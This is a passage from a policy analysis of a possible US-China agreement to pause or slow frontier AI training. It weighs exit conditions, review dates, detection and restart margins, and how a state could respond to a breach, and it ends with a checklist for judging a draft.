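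Scher and colleagues sketch a longer route to their treaty. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. They would then exchange confidential lists of data centres every year and give notice of large training runs. They would limit training only after testing inspections. The Center for American Progress suggested an even smaller start, by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposed sharing information about risks without expecting an agreement at that stage. But if each stage before the limits took six months, the limits would arrive after a year and a half, by which time more capable AI could have made them harder to verify.

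Slowing instead of halting protects the leader against a secret breach. If the United States and China both halted and China secretly restarted, it would catch up in about seven months. If both instead moved at half speed and China secretly returned to full effort, the American lead would shrink from five months to 2.5 over the same seven months, on the same assumption about diffusion. But dangerous capabilities would keep arriving during a slowdown, and inspectors would find it harder to tell half speed from full speed than to tell a stopped programme from a running one. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives another reason to prefer slow progress, which is that a full halt could collapse within about a decade.

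A complying state that continues safety research keeps the results if the agreement fails. In Gan's model, a joint pause with safety research cuts the risk from 80% in a race to 27% if the pause lasts 12 months and to 7% if it lasts 24. If the first country to finish does not end the danger from both countries, the risk with a 24-month pause is still 79%, mostly because the second country does too little safety work.

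An agreement can require the follower to match the leader's safety research. In Gan's model, this lowers the remaining risk by 22% for the shorter pause and 39% for the longer one, if the first state to finish ends the danger. Inspectors would have to check the safety work as well, and in Gan's example the requirement prolongs cooperation as long as monitoring costs rise by no more than 27%. A state could also cheat by labelling forbidden work as safety research.

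### Ways an agreement can end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, rates conditions for loosening or ending a cap on training compute. A good condition should be met only when the danger has fallen, and all parties should be able to verify it. It should also leave each state enough freedom to withdraw, and it should have worked in earlier treaties. The ratings are Finke's own judgements.

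| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written down | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
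| Conditions that the parties write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight and sovereignty the next most. No single condition does well on every criterion, so the paper recommends a combination. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation drafted conditions for loosening the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, any party could withdraw on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and the parties would need time to stay ahead of an outsider that was building one.

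Automatic expiry helps the complying state by letting it restart without proving a breach. It also limits the harm from an undetected breach, provided the pause is shorter than the catch-up time. That time is 12 months in Gan's example and probably about seven months for China.

Renewal weakens this protection. A hidden programme that began in the first term would carry on into the next, so a government should renew only after inspectors have cleared the previous term. Finke points out other drawbacks of a fixed date. Developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing for a burst of development, and lobbyists know when to press governments. The term also ends on that date whether or not AI has become safer.

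### Choosing a review date

For a halt, a simple sum shows how long the protection lasts:

margin = catch-up time − time to detect a breach − time to restart

The table uses Gan's catch-up times, which shrink as both countries install more chips, and assumes that the leader needs two months to restart.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Margin if detection takes three months | Margin if detection takes five months |
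|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 3.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 2.1 months | 0.1 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.7 months | −1.3 months |

If detection takes three months, the margin reaches zero at about month 28. A prudent government would not wait that long, because findings will be disputed and leaders will hesitate. If it wants two months in reserve, it has them until about month 18. The two governments could review the pause at month 12 and let it lapse at month 18 unless both chose to renew it.

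If detection takes five months, the reserve runs out shortly after month 10, so the review should come at month 6 and the pause lapse at month 10. Two extra months of detection shorten the safe pause by about eight months, because the catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month for each month of the pause.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues schedules review conferences every three years. By this measure they would come too late, and Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter. Their draft would also let the Executive Council limit the annual production of AI chips so that no party could stockpile them for a quick exit, but this would leave fewer chips for hospitals, offices and everyone else using permitted AI.

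The margin would be much smaller if China were closer to the United States than Gan's main example assumes. For a follower that gets 41% of its progress from diffusion, the catch-up time is 7.6 months at the start and 4.6 after a year. With three-month detection, the margin starts at 2.6 months, falls below the two-month reserve after about two months, and is gone by about month 10. With five-month detection, it never reaches two months. This case is probably closer to the two countries' real position, and it is a strong reason to prefer a slowdown to a halt, at least until inspections have proved fast.

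A fixed detection time also makes inspection look more reliable than it is, because the margin is the time left if inspectors find a breach on schedule, and they may not. If they have a 75% chance of finding one at a declared company within seven months, as estimated earlier, they have only a 45% chance of finding it within three months, assuming a constant detection rate.

### Leaving after a breach

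A notice period adds to the time a complying state needs to respond to a breach. Scher and colleagues' draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. If detecting a breach takes three months and restarting takes two, a state that waited out its notice would need 17 months, five more than the 12-month catch-up time on the first day. With Finke's four-month notice period it would need nine months, which is short enough at first but too long after about month 10.

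Long notice is still useful against a rival that wants to leave and race, so a draft should require it for withdrawal without cause but allow immediate suspension after a defined finding. General treaty law is too slow for such a suspension. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to suspend a two-party treaty after a material breach by the other, but Article 65 requires at least three months' notice except in cases of special urgency.

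The finding should rest on facts that inspectors can establish quickly, such as an undeclared group of chips above the legal size, a training run above the limit or a refusal to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues would give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, compared with the ten days allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a finding needed the votes of both founding members of the Executive Council, either could block a finding against itself. A better rule would give an independent technical panel a few weeks to decide, after which the complaining state could act on its own judgement. A mistaken finding could still wreck a sound agreement. To reduce that risk, the complaining state could resume only part of its research at first and stop again if the accused state cleared itself.

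Scher and colleagues deliberately make withdrawal hard. A state that leaves would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and other states could still attack its AI projects if it worked towards superintelligence. The withdrawal article makes no exception for a state that leaves because another one cheated. This is consistent with their belief that superintelligence would be disastrous whoever built it, but a government that fears a Chinese lead more than it fears superintelligence would not sign.

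### Objections to conditional terms

Exit rights can weaken a state's promise to comply by making it easier to abandon. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed course before the notice period ended, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But sanctions did not stop North Korea, so making exit more painful does not guarantee that a state will stay. Finke argues that a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to violate the agreement, and it may never sign. Allowing quick exit only when there is evidence of a breach addresses much of the problem, because a state that simply changes its mind still has to wait.

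Preparation to restart is harder to deal with, because it looks like preparation to cheat. A company that can resume in two months must keep its research team, code and chips ready, as Soviet laboratories stayed ready during the test moratorium. Banning preparation would also be risky. If restarting took six months instead of two, the margin in Gan's main example, where detection takes three months, would be three months on the first day and would vanish soon after month 10. The best compromise is probably to allow both countries the same declared preparations, keep them visible to inspectors, and require public notice before research resumes.

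Conditions can also leave each side waiting for the other. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it, and 30 years after it opened for signature, it is still not in force. A common start date helps once both governments want a deal, but before then one of them may have to move first.

A first move should be useful even if no one reciprocates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recommends sharing solutions to the problem of keeping AI under control, since no state benefits if a rival loses control of its system. For similar reasons, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests that one laboratory could begin alone by publishing its decisions and naming who has the power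 to make them. Such steps show goodwill, but they involve too little sacrifice to prove that a government would accept slower progress.

A temporary slowdown would be better evidence. The United States could cut its research speed by 20% for three months, invite China to match the cut under inspection, and let the cut expire if China did not. It would lose at most 0.6 months of progress. But China might need longer to respond. If the United States kept the cut in place for seven months, the time it took to respond itself in 1958, it would lose 1.4 months, more than a quarter of a five-month lead. There is only about a 10% chance that China would copy an American slowdown without a deal, so the slowdown makes sense mainly if the extra time for safety work is worth having even if China doesn't match it.

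### A checklist for judging a draft

- Does each side's restraint start on the same condition, and what happens if the rival refuses?
- If the leader moves first, how many months of its lead can it lose before the limit lifts?
- Do the parties slow down or halt, and can inspectors tell whether they are complying?
- Does safety research continue on both sides, and who checks it?
- Are detection and restart together at least two months shorter than the catch-up time, using a realistic estimate for China?
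- Does the first review come before that reserve runs out, and does the limit lapse unless both sides renew it?
- Do chip stocks keep growing during the agreement?
- Which facts count as a breach, who decides, and can the accused state block the decision?
- Can a complying state suspend its duties at once after a finding, while a state leaving without cause has to give long notice?
- Which preparations for restarting may each side keep, and where can inspectors see them?
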